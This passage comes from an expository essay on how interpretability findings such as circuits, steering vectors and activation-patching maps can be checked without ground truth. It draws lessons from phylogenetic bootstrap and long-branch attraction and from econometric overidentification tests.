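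The circuits looked specialised. The average Jaccard index between circuits from different bands was 0.76 in the smallest model and only 0.37 in the largest, slightly lower than between circuits from the same band. Some connections appeared in the circuits for just one band. If those connections did something special for that band, adding them to the core shared by all the circuits should help mainly there. The researchers measured

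*transfer efficiency = average gain in accuracy on the other bands / gain on the original band*

In the largest model, the gains were 0.733 and 0.756, for an efficiency of 97%. The lowest efficiency in any model was 81%, so connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Activations could also be exchanged between bands. In the four larger models, swapping the final activation between prompts from different bands made the output follow the source prompt at least 94% of the time, about as often as swapping within a band.

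Whole circuits transferred less evenly. In the largest model, circuits found on rarer words were right 92.1% of the time on more common words, while those found on common words were right only 71.7% of the time on rarer ones. The paper attributes the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger. That is consistent with a shared mechanism, but a single common-word circuit would still have been a poor account of how the model handles rare words.

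A positive control showed that the procedure can detect different mechanisms. The researchers trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or look up a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six networks, disabling attention heads damaged copying but not memory, and disabling MLPs did the opposite, so the two rules used different parts of the network. The procedure found different circuits for the two rules in all six, with a Jaccard index of 0.211. Connections specific to one rule did nothing for the other, with a transfer efficiency of −6%. This is a better positive control than Quirke's because it tests nearly the whole procedure, although separate routes in a large pretrained model might be harder to detect.

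The test behind the negative result also had limited statistical power. The smallest same-band advantage it had an 80% chance of detecting was 0.013 to 0.026 in accuracy, depending on the model. The researchers did find advantages of 0.016 to 0.029, which disappeared when the signals outside the circuit were replaced with zeros. But this replacement also reduced the larger models' accuracy to near chance, leaving little to compare. The procedure also keeps or drops a connection at all tokens at once, so it would miss a difference if a model used the same connection at different tokens for rare and common words.

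Coarse evaluation would have hidden most of this. It commonly keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, instead of only the connections the search selected. This raised the shared core's accuracy by 0.85 in the largest model, from 0.12, and by 0.22 in the smallest. A circuit can pass a transfer test at this level because the evaluation has restored the connections it was missing.

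A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99% across three frequency bands. Circuits had a detectable advantage on their own band in only one of the five models. But the circuits for rarer nouns were not consistently larger, and in four of the models the common-noun circuits transferred better. The asymmetry in the copying task therefore isn't a general rule about rare words.

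### Predicting whether a steering vector will work

Steering vectors are useful only if they work on new prompts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested them on 36 multiple-choice datasets about an assistant's personality and attitudes. For each dataset, they computed a vector for Llama 2 from 250 training examples and tested it on 500 other questions. Each training example included one answer that showed the target behaviour and one that didn't.

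They repeated this with seven ways of writing the training prompts. All seven moved the model towards the behaviour on average, but each moved 29% to 43% of the test samples the wrong way. The share varied from 3% to 50% between datasets. Recomputing the steering vectors from new training examples would not have revealed these failures, since vectors from different large samples had cosine similarities above 0.99.

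Two statistics from the training activations predicted success before any steering. The first is the agreement between the individual examples and their average:

*agreement = average of cos(difference for one example, steering vector)*

If the examples point in many directions, their average may represent none of them well. The second statistic projects all the activations onto the steering direction and measures how well the two kinds of answer separate:

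*d′ = |mean with the behaviour − mean without it| / √(½ × (variance with + variance without))*

Suppose the two means are 1 and −1. If each group has a standard deviation of 0.5, *d′* is 4, and if the values are normally distributed, about 2% lie on the wrong side of the midpoint. With a standard deviation of 2, *d′* is 1 and about 31% do. In Braun and colleagues' experiments, datasets with higher agreement and higher *d′* had larger steering effects and fewer samples that moved in the wrong direction.

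Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor resembles the square of *d′* but counts the variance in every direction:

*signal-to-noise ratio = (length of the steering vector)² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)*

The ratio's correlation with steerability was between 0.69 and 0.82 in each model. Over all the models it was 0.76, which corresponds to about 58% of the variance, and it barely fell when Bhattarai and Alhanai controlled for the dataset or the layer. To find out why the two were correlated, they generated synthetic activations with a known behaviour direction. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the cosine between the estimated and the true direction. This suggests that steering fails when the vector is poorly aligned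 with the true direction, although they acknowledge that a third factor could explain both.

These statistics take little compute and seem worth reporting for every steering vector. However, steerability in the second study is the slope of the average preference as the vector gets stronger, so a dataset can score well even if the vector shifts preference the wrong way on many of its prompts. Both studies also tested each vector on questions from the dataset that produced it. Braun (2025) notes in his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that vectors also work poorly in contexts unlike those used to build them. Neither statistic has been shown to predict this failure.

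### Steering far beyond the natural range

Even a vector that works on new prompts may not do what its name suggests. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, began with a case where an intervention does change a model's internal state. They trained a language model to read a series of moves and write down the state of a puzzle after each one. The state included a bit that depended on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the activations at one token without changing the written text.

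If the model computes from the flipped bit, the next state should depend on both the flip and the next move. An intervention that only favoured one answer would favour it whatever the next move was. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the move to the flipped bit 80% and 91% of the time, compared with about 2% for similar edits in other directions. Changing the next move also tended to change the result correctly.

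Shih and colleagues then tested function vectors in two ordinary tasks, putting verbs into the past tense with Qwen and translating English into Spanish with Llama. The prompts contained examples of the task, but with the answers shuffled so that they no longer matched the words. For a reference effect, they copied the final token's activations from a correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later one. Each intervention's score is

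*average gain from the intervention / average gain from the reference*

where the gain is the increase in the model's preference for the right answer.

| Intervention on the shuffled prompt | Qwen | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct prompt's activation, at one layer | 0.014 | −0.015 |
| Function vector, scaled to the natural change | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| Function vector, usual size | 0.544 | 0.824 |
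| Other directions, same usual size | 0.175 to 0.665 | −0.316 to 0.085 |

The vectors that worked were much longer than the typical distance between the activations on the correct prompt and on the shuffled one, by a factor of 77 in Qwen and 26 in Llama. They therefore did not work by recreating the activation that the model normally has at that layer. The direction still mattered in Llama, but in Qwen several directions from other sources worked at least as well as the function vector, so its success there is little evidence about the task it was built from.

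In another test, Shih and colleagues changed the context by reassigning the output labels while keeping the task the same. The unedited models switched to the new labels, but the steering effect did not reverse and remained partly tied to the old labels. If the steering vector represented the abstract task, its effect should have switched to the new labels too.

The results don't rule out a natural task state. The one-layer test replaced only the final token's activation, so information about the shuffled examples could still reach later layers from earlier tokens. Shih and colleagues also chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so the figures of 77 and 26 may not be typical.

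### Success through a route the model does not use

An intervention can also succeed by connecting two parts of the network that don't normally interact. Makelov, Lange and Nanda described an early version of this problem in 2023. It involves one direction that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and a second that can change the output but is normally inactive. Patching along a mixture of the two activates the second direction based on the input's value along the first, which creates a causal effect that the network doesn't have in ordinary runs.

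Zhengxuan Wu and others pointed out in a 2024 reply that a genuine representation may overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so an intervention that uses such a direction isn't necessarily misleading. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a broader problem that this reply doesn't remove. The problem can arise even when both directions are active and useful in the network, if they serve unrelated purposes.

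Their main example is deliberately absurd. They looked for a feature in Pythia-1b that makes verbs singular after "the man" and plural after "the woman". English has no such rule, and the model doesn't follow one. A simplified version with two numbers shows how the search can still succeed. Let *u* be −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", and let the verb be singular when *v* is negative and plural when it is positive. Both subjects are singular, so *v* is −1 for both. Now describe each activation by two new coordinates:

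*a = u and b = v − u*

For "man", *a* is −1 and *b* is 0. Replace *a* with its value from "woman", which is 1, and keep *b*. Converting back gives

*v = a + b = 1 + 0 = 1*

and the verb becomes plural. The reverse swap gives *v* = −3, and the verb stays singular, as the imaginary rule requires. Every swap between a "man" prompt and a "woman" prompt therefore gives the verb that the rule requires, although *u* had no effect on the verb until the new coordinates linked it to *v*. The fit isn't perfect, because swapping between two "woman" prompts changes nothing and leaves the verb singular, where the rule requires a plural.

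Restricting a search to linear maps prevents the perfect fits to random networks described earlier, but it does not prevent this problem, because the map in this example is linear. Sutter and colleagues prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever one direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and another controls the output. They prove a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. In their experiments, the successful maps combined a rotation with a linear map on only two dimensions. These maps also worked on held-out prompts, so testing on more prompts of the same kind would not have exposed the error.

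In a second, less absurd case, an existing benchmark proposes that a language model adding two numbers might represent the carry as a separate variable. In 27 + 64, for example, the carry is the one that moves from the units to the tens. Sutter and colleagues found a map in Llama 3.1 8B that seemed to confirm this proposal. When they replaced the carry in this sum with its value from a sum that needed none, the model's answer typically changed from 91 to 81, as the proposal predicts.

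Three further tests suggest that the model doesn't use this feature to add:

- **Where ordinary prompts lie.** Sutter and colleagues moved activations to many points in the two-dimensional space and recorded the answers. The presence of a carry varied along one diagonal, while the effect on the answer varied along the other. For real subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.
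- **Removal.** Without the two dimensions, the model still got 98.8% of sums right, compared with 99.1% normally. Removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model might have compensated for the loss, so this is good evidence but not proof.
- **A wrong rule.** They could also train the intervention to change the answer by amounts other than ten. A real carry shouldn't do that.

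The last test is the most widely useful because it works like a null baseline. Before trusting a map that finds the expected rule, a researcher can check whether the same kind of map also finds a rule the network certainly doesn't follow.

### When a result carries over

Causal inference has a name for the question of when a result from one setting holds in another, transportability, and Joshi and colleagues recommend that interpretability researchers adopt it. An experiment on a set of prompts estimates an average effect for those prompts. Predicting the average for a different mix of prompts takes further assumptions. In the simplest case,

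*effect in the new setting = sum over prompt types of (effect on that type × its share in the new setting)*

Suppose a steering vector raises the model's preference for an answer by 2 on statements and lowers it by 1 on questions. If 80% of the test prompts are statements and the rest are questions, the average effect is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4. If only 20% of the prompts it is later used on are statements, the average effect is 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4. The vector then lowers the preference on average, although its effect on each type of prompt hasn't changed.

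The formula requires that the effect on each type of prompt be the same in both settings, and that every type appear in the original experiment. A new kind of jailbreak would not have appeared there, and equal effects are hard to guarantee when nobody knows which properties of a prompt matter. In the study by Braun and colleagues, a large share of samples moved the wrong way, which shows how much effects can vary even within one dataset. A researcher should therefore report the effect for each type of prompt as well as the average.

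A direction in one network has no fixed meaning in another. The networks' vectors may differ in length, and even if the lengths match, the same position can stand for different things. Researchers therefore usually rebuild the intervention from the new model's own activations. Shih and colleagues did this for their puzzle, and flipping the bit worked even better in Mistral-7B, at 93% and 94%. Bhattarai and Alhanai computed new steering vectors for each of their six models. Such results show that the method for building the intervention carries over, but not that the models share a mechanism. To move the vector itself, a researcher has to learn a map from one network's activations to the other's, and that map could link unrelated directions, as the map from gender to verb number did.

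## How phylogenetics tests trees that nobody observed

Biologists who reconstruct evolution also work without ground truth, since nobody watched the lineages split. A phylogenetic tree is a hypothesis about the order of those splits. If it groups species A with B and places C outside that group, it implies that A and B share an ancestor that C does not.

To infer a tree, a biologist lines up the same stretch of DNA from each species. Each column of the resulting table is a site, a position that the species inherited from a common ancestor. The outgroup in this invented example is a species that biologists already know is outside the group being studied.

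| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | G | T | C | A | T |
| B | G | T | C | G | C |
| C | A | C | T | A | T |
| Outgroup | A | C | T | G | C |

At sites 1 to 3, A and B have the same letter while C matches the outgroup. One mutation in an ancestor of A and B would explain each of these sites. One mutation in an ancestor of A and C would explain each of sites 4 and 5. Parsimony, one of the oldest methods, chooses the tree that needs the fewest mutations. Grouping A with B takes 3 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 7 mutations, grouping A with C takes 8, and grouping B with C takes 10, so parsimony groups A with B.

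Many biologists now prefer a statistical model of how often each letter changes into each of the others. Maximum likelihood chooses the tree that makes the observed table most probable:

*likelihood = P(site 1 | tree, model) × P(site 2 | tree, model) × …*

When they have many genes, they either join them into one long table or infer a tree for each gene and combine the trees.

### The bootstrap

Three sites against two is weak evidence. *Confidence Limits on Phylogenies* (Felsenstein, 1985) proposed measuring the uncertainty with the bootstrap, which Méloux and colleagues later used to resample prompts for circuits.

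1. Draw sites at random from the table, with repeats allowed, until the new table has as many sites as the original.
2. Infer a tree from the new table with the same method.
3. Repeat many times. Felsenstein used 50 new tables in his own example, and computers now make larger numbers easy.
4. For each group in the tree, report the percentage of the new trees that contain it.

Suppose the first draw consists of sites 2, 5, 5, 4 and 1. Two of these favour A with B and three favour A with C, so the new tree groups A with C. A draw returns A with B whenever at least three of its five sites come from sites 1 to 3. Each site drawn has a 60% chance of doing so, and the probability is therefore

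*10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.68*

The group of A and B has a bootstrap support of 68%. Felsenstein proposed treating 95% as statistically significant.

Bootstrap support for a group shows how securely the data determine the method's answer, whether or not that answer is right. It is not the probability that the group is real. Felsenstein wrote that the interval contains "the phylogeny that would be estimated on repeated sampling of many characters", and warned that this phylogeny may differ from the true one.

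The percentage also applies to one group at a time. Two groups with 95% support each may appear together in only 90% of the trees. The calculation also assumes that traits evolve independently. If 50 traits carry only as much independent information as 30, the new trees will vary too little and the support will be too high. Felsenstein considered this lack of independence the most serious practical problem with the method.

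### When more data make a wrong tree more certain

Felsenstein (1978), in *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading*, had already shown how a method can converge on the wrong answer. Take three species whose true tree groups A with B. Each trait starts in an original state and can change once, but can't change back. On the long branches leading to A and to C, a trait has a 40% chance of changing. On the short branch leading to B, and on the short branch that A and B share, the chance is 10%. (These numbers are chosen for illustration; the formulas are Felsenstein's.)

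| Which species have the new state | Grouping favoured | Probability for each trait |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | A with B (true) | 0.6 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.082 |
| A and C | A with C | 0.4² × 0.9² = 0.130 |
| B and C | B with C | 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.022 |

The first row adds up two ways for A and B to match. The trait either changed in their shared ancestor or changed separately in each. In the second row, A and C match only because they changed independently, but the long branches make these coincidences more common than real evidence of ancestry. Parsimony counts traits, so it groups A with C.

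With 100 traits, typical counts would be 8, 13 and 2, and about 85% of bootstrap trees would support the wrong group. With 1,000 traits, that support would exceed 99.9%. Biologists call this error long-branch attraction. When the short branches have a 10% chance of change, parsimony fails once the chance on the long branches exceeds about 33%. When the chances are small, this threshold is roughly the square root of the chance on the short branches, so a 1% chance on the short branches gives a threshold of about 10% on the long ones. Parsimony can therefore fail even when changes are rare on every branch, if the rates are unequal enough.

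Maximum likelihood typically avoids this problem if its model of evolution is right, but models of protein evolution are often too simple. A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 kinds, and a site-homogeneous model assumes that they occur in the same proportions at every site. Suppose a site can tolerate only two amino acids, in equal proportions. Two lineages that have each changed many times there will match by chance half the time. A model that assumes all 20 are equally likely puts the chance at 5%, so it attributes most of these chance matches to inheritance. Site-heterogeneous models let the proportions differ from site to site.

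Redmond and McLysaght (2021) tested this in *Evidence for sponges as sister to all other animals from partitioned phylogenomics*, using three datasets known to produce long-branch errors. Biologists are confident about the right answers because better samples of species and closer outgroups correct the errors. The table gives the bootstrap support for the wrong tree under four increasingly flexible sets of models.

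| Fast-evolving species in the dataset | Simplest | Second | Third | Most flexible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A parasite related to fungi | 99% | 96% | 81% | Right tree |
| Roundworms | 79% | Right tree | Right tree | Right tree |
| Flatworms | 100% | 90% | 82% | 53% |

Support for the wrong tree fell each time the models improved, although for the flatworms even the best models narrowly failed to correct it. So if support for a result shrinks as the model fits better, the result may be a product of the poor fit. Serra Silva and Telford (2026), in *Are interphylum spiralian relationships resolvable?*, found that long branches also inflate support elsewhere in the animal tree, for one placement of the flatworms among their relatives.

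### Counting the genes and sites that agree

In the five-site example, 60% of the sites favoured grouping A with B. In the same proportions, bootstrap support would be about 90% with 50 sites and over 99.99% with 500, even though 40% of the sites would still conflict with that grouping.

Minh, Hahn and Lanfear (2020), in *New Methods to Calculate Concordance Factors for Phylogenomic Datasets*, provide two measures of this disagreement for each branch of a tree. The first uses a separate tree for each gene:

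*gene concordance factor = gene trees that contain the branch / gene trees that could have contained it*

The denominator matters because many datasets lack some genes for some species. A branch inside a tree separates four groups of species, two on each side. A gene can test the branch only if the dataset includes that gene's sequence from at least one species in each group.

To calculate the site concordance factor, the researcher draws one species from each of the four groups and looks at the sites where two of the species share one letter and the other two share another. Each such site supports one of three possible pairings. The factor is the share of these sites that support the pairing in the tree, averaged over many random draws. If the sites contained no information about the branch, the factor would be about 33%.

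Minh and colleagues applied both measures to 3,220 short stretches of DNA from 43 species of lizards and related animals. Every branch but one had 100% bootstrap support. Yet the lowest gene concordance factor was 4.5%, and the lowest site concordance factor was 33.2%, which is no better than chance.

These figures don't prove that the tree is wrong. The stretches averaged only about 400 letters, so many of the separate trees were probably inaccurate, and an inaccurate tree can miss a real branch. Genes can also have different histories. When lineages split in quick succession, an ancestral population may pass on several versions of a gene, and chance determines which descendants keep which version. To distinguish noise from real conflict, Minh and colleagues also count the gene trees that support each of the two rival pairings, and those that break up one of the four groups. A large number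 that break up a group suggests that the gene trees are inaccurate.

In ten datasets, as the number of genes or other stretches of DNA increased from 10 to 200, bootstrap support tended to rise towards 100%, while the concordance factors hardly changed after about the first 30. Bootstrap support reflects how precise the estimate is, whereas concordance factors reflect how much the data agree. Similarly, a larger sample of people gives a more precise average height without making their heights more alike.

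In *Evolutionary Genetics Is the Backbone of Genomic Epidemiology in Fungal Pathogens*, Matute (2026) similarly argues that when tracking disease outbreaks, a single tree built from joined genes can hide exchanges of DNA between lineages. These exchanges matter for following drug resistance.

Concordance factors do not detect a bias that most sites share. In the long-branch example, 56% of the informative traits support the wrong group and 35% support the right one, so a researcher who saw those percentages would have no reason to suspect the result.

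### Sponges or comb jellies

Biologists disagree about whether sponges or comb jellies were the first branch of the animal tree. Sponges have no muscles or nerves, and for most of the twentieth century biologists assumed that they branched off first. Comb jellies have both muscles and nerves, so if they branched off first, either nerves and muscles evolved more than once or sponges lost them.

In 2008, Casey Dunn and others analysed 150 genes from 77 species and found comb jellies first. A study with different data soon put sponges back. By 2011, Philippe, Brinkmann and colleagues (2011), in *Resolving Difficult Phylogenetic Questions*, could compare three large studies with incompatible trees, many of whose branches had bootstrap support above 90%. They found wrongly matched genes and contaminated sequences in two of the datasets, and argued that adding sequences increases misleading similarities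 along with the real signal. (The third dataset was from Philippe's own group.)

The real signal is small. According to Scientific American's *What were the first animals?*, the first split and the next may have been less than five million years apart, and about 600 million years of later mutations have obscured the signal. Comb jellies and the outgroup both sit on long branches, so long-branch attraction would pull comb jellies towards the base of the tree.

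Simple models have consistently put comb jellies first in these datasets, while flexible ones have given both answers. McCarthy, Mulhair and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Orthologous Signal and Model Fit in Datasets*, used undisputed relationships as a control. They kept only the genes whose own trees recovered at least three of five undisputed groups, such as the sponges. Fewer than 10% of the genes recovered the sponges as a group. After the filter, two of the four datasets that had favoured comb jellies favoured sponges instead. The filter left only 29 to 42 genes in each of these four datasets, so the switch is suggestive at best. A gene can also recover the undisputed groups and still be misleading about the oldest split.

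### Four hundred and ninety tests to none

Steenwyk and King (2025), in *Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root of the animal tree*, relied on agreement between methods. They scored every gene in two ways, using joined genes and using separate gene trees, and kept only genes for which both scores favoured the same answer. Of the 785 tests they ran on new and published datasets, 490 supported placing sponges at the root, none supported comb jellies, and 295 were inconclusive.

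Dunn, Zhou and colleagues, in *Response to Integrative phylogenomics positions sponges at the root*, then re-examined the main dataset, in which 82 genes had been counted as support for sponges branching first and six for comb jellies. Of the 82 genes, 45 lacked sequences from comb jellies, the outgroup or both, so they contained no information about which group branched first. The tree they built from the 82 genes alone strongly supported comb jellies branching first.

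They traced the problem to both scores. The score from separate gene trees compared sets of four species with two reference trees. Steenwyk and King had merged sponges with the other animals in the first tree, and comb jellies with the other animals in the second. A set of two sponges and two other animals is irrelevant to the question, but it could match only the second tree, which counted as support for sponges. The dataset had 29 sponges and 13 comb jellies, so these sets far outnumbered the equivalent sets with comb jellies. For the other score, the software needed fully resolved trees, but Steenwyk and King had given it trees with unresolved branches. This produced log-likelihood differences in the thousands, whereas a single gene normally gives a difference below ten.

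With both scores corrected, 370 genes favoured comb jellies and 174 favoured sponges. Steenwyk and King asked to withdraw their paper, and Thorp announced its retraction from *Science* on 5 February 2026, citing the same two faults (*Retraction*, 2026).

The 785 tests varied the data in many ways but kept the faulty scoring, so 490 wins to none was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The two scores also agreed with each other despite the problem. A simple check that could have caught it was to score a gene with no comb-jelly sequences as a null baseline. Another was to look at the size of the log-likelihoods, which was a warning sign, like an implausible L0 in one layer of a network.

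The correction leaves the older worry about long branches in place, so it doesn't settle the question in favour of comb jellies. Evidence from chromosomes, which should be less prone to that error, is in dispute too. *Ancient gene linkages support ctenophores as sister to other animals* (Schultz et al., 2023) compared which genes sit together on the same chromosome. It reports that sponges share several chromosome fusions with most other animals but not with comb jellies. The fusions mix the genes of two chromosomes, which is very hard to reverse. In *Sponges, ctenophores, and the statistical significance of syntenies*, Copley (2025) argues that the study exaggerated the significance of the shared arrangements because its null baseline shuffled genes at random, as though all species were equally distant relatives. Schultz stands by the result.

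Spang and Pisani reviewed the dispute in *Toward a genomic understanding of the tree of life* (February 2026), after the retraction, and judged it "far from closed". They observe that each new dataset could support either tree, depending on the choice of species and model.

### Simulating the direction of error

Kapli and Telford (2020), in *Topology-dependent asymmetry in systematic errors affects phylogenetic placement of Ctenophora and Xenacoelomorpha*, asked which mistake the methods are more likely to make. They fitted a flexible model to real animal proteins, once assuming that sponges branched first and once assuming that comb jellies did. They simulated 100 datasets from each fitted model, then inferred trees from those datasets with both a simple model and a flexible one.

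| Tree used in the simulation | Right answer, simple model | Right answer, flexible model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comb jellies first | 100% | 100% |
| Sponges first | 2% | 88% |

All the errors put comb jellies first. When sponges really came first, the simple model made this error 98% of the time, usually with high bootstrap support. When comb jellies came first, neither model ever put sponges first. As a control, Kapli and Telford also simulated data under the simple model, and on those data both models always found the right tree. The errors therefore come from fitting a simple model to complicated data.

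These percentages give likelihood ratios. If a simple model puts comb jellies first, the ratio is 1.00/0.98, or 1.02, which is almost no evidence. If a flexible model puts them first, the ratio is 1.00/0.12, or about 8, which would raise belief in comb jellies from 50% to 89%. If a flexible model puts sponges first, the ratio in favor of sponges is probably at least 0.88/0.036, or 24, because zero errors in 100 simulations is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3.6%.

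Kapli and Telford conclude that systematic error probably explains the studies that favour comb jellies as the first branch, and that sponges are the more credible candidate. The first conclusion is reasonable for studies with simple models, but a likelihood ratio near 1 favours neither group. Support for sponges has to come from analyses that place them first, and analyses with flexible models have not done so consistently.

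The ratios also depend on how closely the simulated proteins resemble real ones. Kapli and Telford acknowledge that real proteins may have evolved in ways that even the flexible model leaves out. If so, the model's real error rate could be higher than 12%.

They measured a similar bias in a dispute about a group of simple marine worms by mixing data simulated under the two rival trees. When the mixture is even, an unbiased method should choose each tree about half the time, but the flexible model chose the same tree every time. The other tree won only when it had supplied 90% of the data. Removing the fastest-evolving worms reduced the bias and raised the simple model's success rate on the tree it had usually missed from 10% to 52% of simulations.

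### Checking a model against data it generates

Comparing models shows which of them fits best, but the best may still fit badly. Posterior predictive analysis tests a model on its own.

1. Fit the model and tree to the real sequences.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate many datasets of the same size.
3. Choose a statistic that matters for the suspected error and compute it on the real data and on every simulated dataset.
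4. Compare them:

*z = (real value − average simulated value) / standard deviation of the simulated values*

A good statistic for long-branch attraction is the average number of different amino acids at a site, because unrelated lineages match by chance more often when fewer amino acids can occur there. In an invented example, real proteins average 4.0 per site, while datasets generated by a simple model have a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. Then *z* is −20, and the model will seriously underestimate how often these chance matches occur.

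McCarthy and colleagues used this kind of analysis and found that the flexible model fitted all five of their datasets better after filtering. A better fit doesn't guarantee the right tree, however, and their filtered datasets still disagreed. A model can also reproduce one statistic but miss another that affects the answer.

### A tree made in the laboratory

In 1992, David Hillis and others tested tree-building methods on a history they had created. They grew bacteriophage T7, a virus that infects bacteria, with a chemical that causes mutations. At intervals they divided the population and let the parts evolve separately, until they had eight lineages and an outgroup. They recorded every split and kept the ancestors.

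They then mapped where certain enzymes cut the DNA of the final viruses, and gave these maps to five tree-building methods. Eight lineages can form

*3 × 5 × 7 × 9 × 11 × 13 = 135,135*

different rooted trees, and all five methods found the right one. They differed in their estimates of how much change had occurred on each branch. One of the methods could also reconstruct the ancestors' maps, and its reconstructions were more than 98% accurate.

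This is excellent evidence that the methods can work, but it comes from a single, fairly easy history. The splits were evenly spaced, so the tree lacked the combination of long and short branches that makes the animal tree so difficult. All five methods were right here, but that doesn't show how often they would be wrong together on a harder tree. The same problem arises when researchers plant a known mechanism in a network, because a method that recovers a simple mechanism may fail on a complicated one.

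### Borrowing these checks for neural networks

When researchers bootstrap a circuit, they have to decide what to resample. Suppose 1,000 prompts come from ten sentence templates. Prompts from the same template are much alike, so they are not independent. Drawing prompts one at a time keeps the ten templates in nearly the same proportions, so the circuit may look very stable. Drawing ten whole templates with replacement leaves out about 35% of them on average (0.9¹⁰), so researchers can see how much the circuit depends on the choice of templates. Felsenstein reports a similar suggestion by Walter Fitch that when biologists have split a trait into several columns, they should draw all of those columns together.

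A concordance factor for circuits would be the share of prompts whose own circuit contains a given connection, counting only prompts where the connection could have mattered. Suppose a model uses one attention head on 60% of prompts and another on the rest, and the analysis keeps whichever head matters on more prompts. With 500 prompts, practically every bootstrap sample would return the first head, just as 500 sites would return A with B. The concordance factor would be 60%, which would reveal the second head. The two groups of subject-verb agreement prompts that Wu and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are probably an example. Circuits from single prompts are noisy, as trees from short genes are, so a low value could also mean that the prompts contain too little information. The value expected by chance depends on the size of the circuit and is about 0.6% for 200 connections out of 32,491.

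Posterior predictive analysis could test an SAE. A researcher would draw latent strengths at random, each with its observed frequency, and add up the corresponding directions, scaled by these strengths, to make artificial activations. The researcher would then train a second SAE on them with the same L0 and number of latents as the first. If the second SAE reconstructs the artificial activations much better than the first reconstructs the real ones, the real activations probably have structure that the SAE's assumptions leave out.

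The simulations by Kapli and Telford suggest a test for rival accounts of a mechanism. If one account places a computation in early layers and the other places it in late layers, a researcher could train small networks of each kind, run the same analysis on all of them and count the errors in each direction. There is some reason to expect an imbalance, since cross-layer transcoders can turn a chain of steps into direct connections from early latents. If the analysis often misclassified late networks as early but never misclassified early networks as late, a finding of "late" in a real model would be strong evidence and a finding of "early" would be weak evidence.

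For this kind of test, biologists can fit a model of mutation to the real sequences and simulate from it. Nobody has a comparable model of how training produces mechanisms in a large network, so an error rate from small trained networks is a rougher guide. Biologists can also usually assume that the species had one history, even if some genes departed from it. A network may have several circuits that can each produce the behaviour alone, in which case a low concordance factor might describe it accurately.

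## How econometrics tests assumptions that cannot be observed

Economists often want to know what a policy or decision caused but usually can't run an experiment to find out. For example, people who stay in school longer earn more, but they may also have more ability or richer parents, and either could raise their wages without any extra schooling. An ordinary regression, which compares people with more and less schooling, includes these influences in its estimate of schooling's effect on wages. Nobody observes what the same person would have earned with one year less of school, so the estimate can't be checked against the true effect.

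An instrument is something that changes how much schooling people get without affecting their wages in any other way. Baum, Schaffer and Stillman (2003), in *Instrumental variables and GMM*, require an instrument to be relevant, meaning that it changes schooling, and valid, meaning that it is unrelated to everything else that affects wages. Economists can measure relevance but can't measure validity directly, because "everything else" includes things that nobody recorded.

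In an invented example, one more year of schooling raises the logarithm of wages by 0.05, or wages by about 5%. An instrument divides people into two groups, and

*estimate = difference in log wages / difference in years of schooling*

If the groups differ by *d* years of schooling, and their log wages also differ by *c* for other reasons, this becomes

*estimate = (0.05 × d + c) / d = 0.05 + c/d*

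| What separates the groups | *d* | *c* | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A law that made some people leave school later | 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Growing up near a college | 0.5 | 0.025 | 0.10 |
| Growing up in a city | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

Wages tend to be higher in college towns and in large cities, so two of these instruments are invalid. An economist sees only the estimates, not the column for *c*.

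### Two instruments for one effect

An economist with two instruments has two estimates of the same number, *b₁* and *b₂*, and can test whether they differ by more than chance would explain. This check is impossible with one instrument because there is no second estimate to compare. In *The Estimation of Economic Relationships using Instrumental Variables*, Sargan (1958) studied the case of more instruments than the minimum. The resulting check is called the overidentification test or the Sargan test, and a more general form is called Hansen's J-test.

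Suppose the two estimates have standard errors *s₁* and *s₂* and their errors are unrelated. No single effect *b* can match both estimates exactly, so the economist looks for the compromise that minimises

*(b₁ − b)² / s₁² + (b₂ − b)² / s₂²*

The best *b* is an average that gives more weight to the more precise estimate. Putting it back into the formula leaves

*J = (b₁ − b₂)² / (s₁² + s₂²)*

If both instruments are valid, *J* exceeds 3.84 in only 5% of samples, so a larger value counts as a failure. Estimates from the same people usually have correlated errors, in which case twice their covariance must be subtracted from the denominator of *J*. With *r* instruments and *q* unknown effects, the estimated effects can be chosen to satisfy *q* conditions exactly even if some instruments are invalid, which leaves *r* − *q* conditions to test.

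The college and the school-leaving law give estimates of 0.10 and 0.05. With standard errors of 0.02, *J* is 0.0025/0.0008, or 3.1, and the pair passes although one instrument is invalid. The test would reject this pair in about 42% of samples. Four times as much data would halve the standard errors, raise *J* to 12.5 and raise the rejection rate to about 94%. A rejection wouldn't show which instrument was invalid, and the compromise estimate of 0.075 would also be wrong.

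The college and the city both give 0.10. They pass as often as a valid pair, however much data the economist collects, because the test sees only

*b₁ − b₂ = c₁/d₁ − c₂/d₂*

Subtracting one instrument's estimate from the other's cancels the true effect, just as the truth cancels in triple collocation, but it also cancels any bias the two instruments share. A pair whose only bias is shared is therefore as likely to pass the test as a valid pair, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1. *A note on the (in)consistency of the test of overidentifying restrictions* (2012) describes in general which violations the test can miss even with unlimited data.

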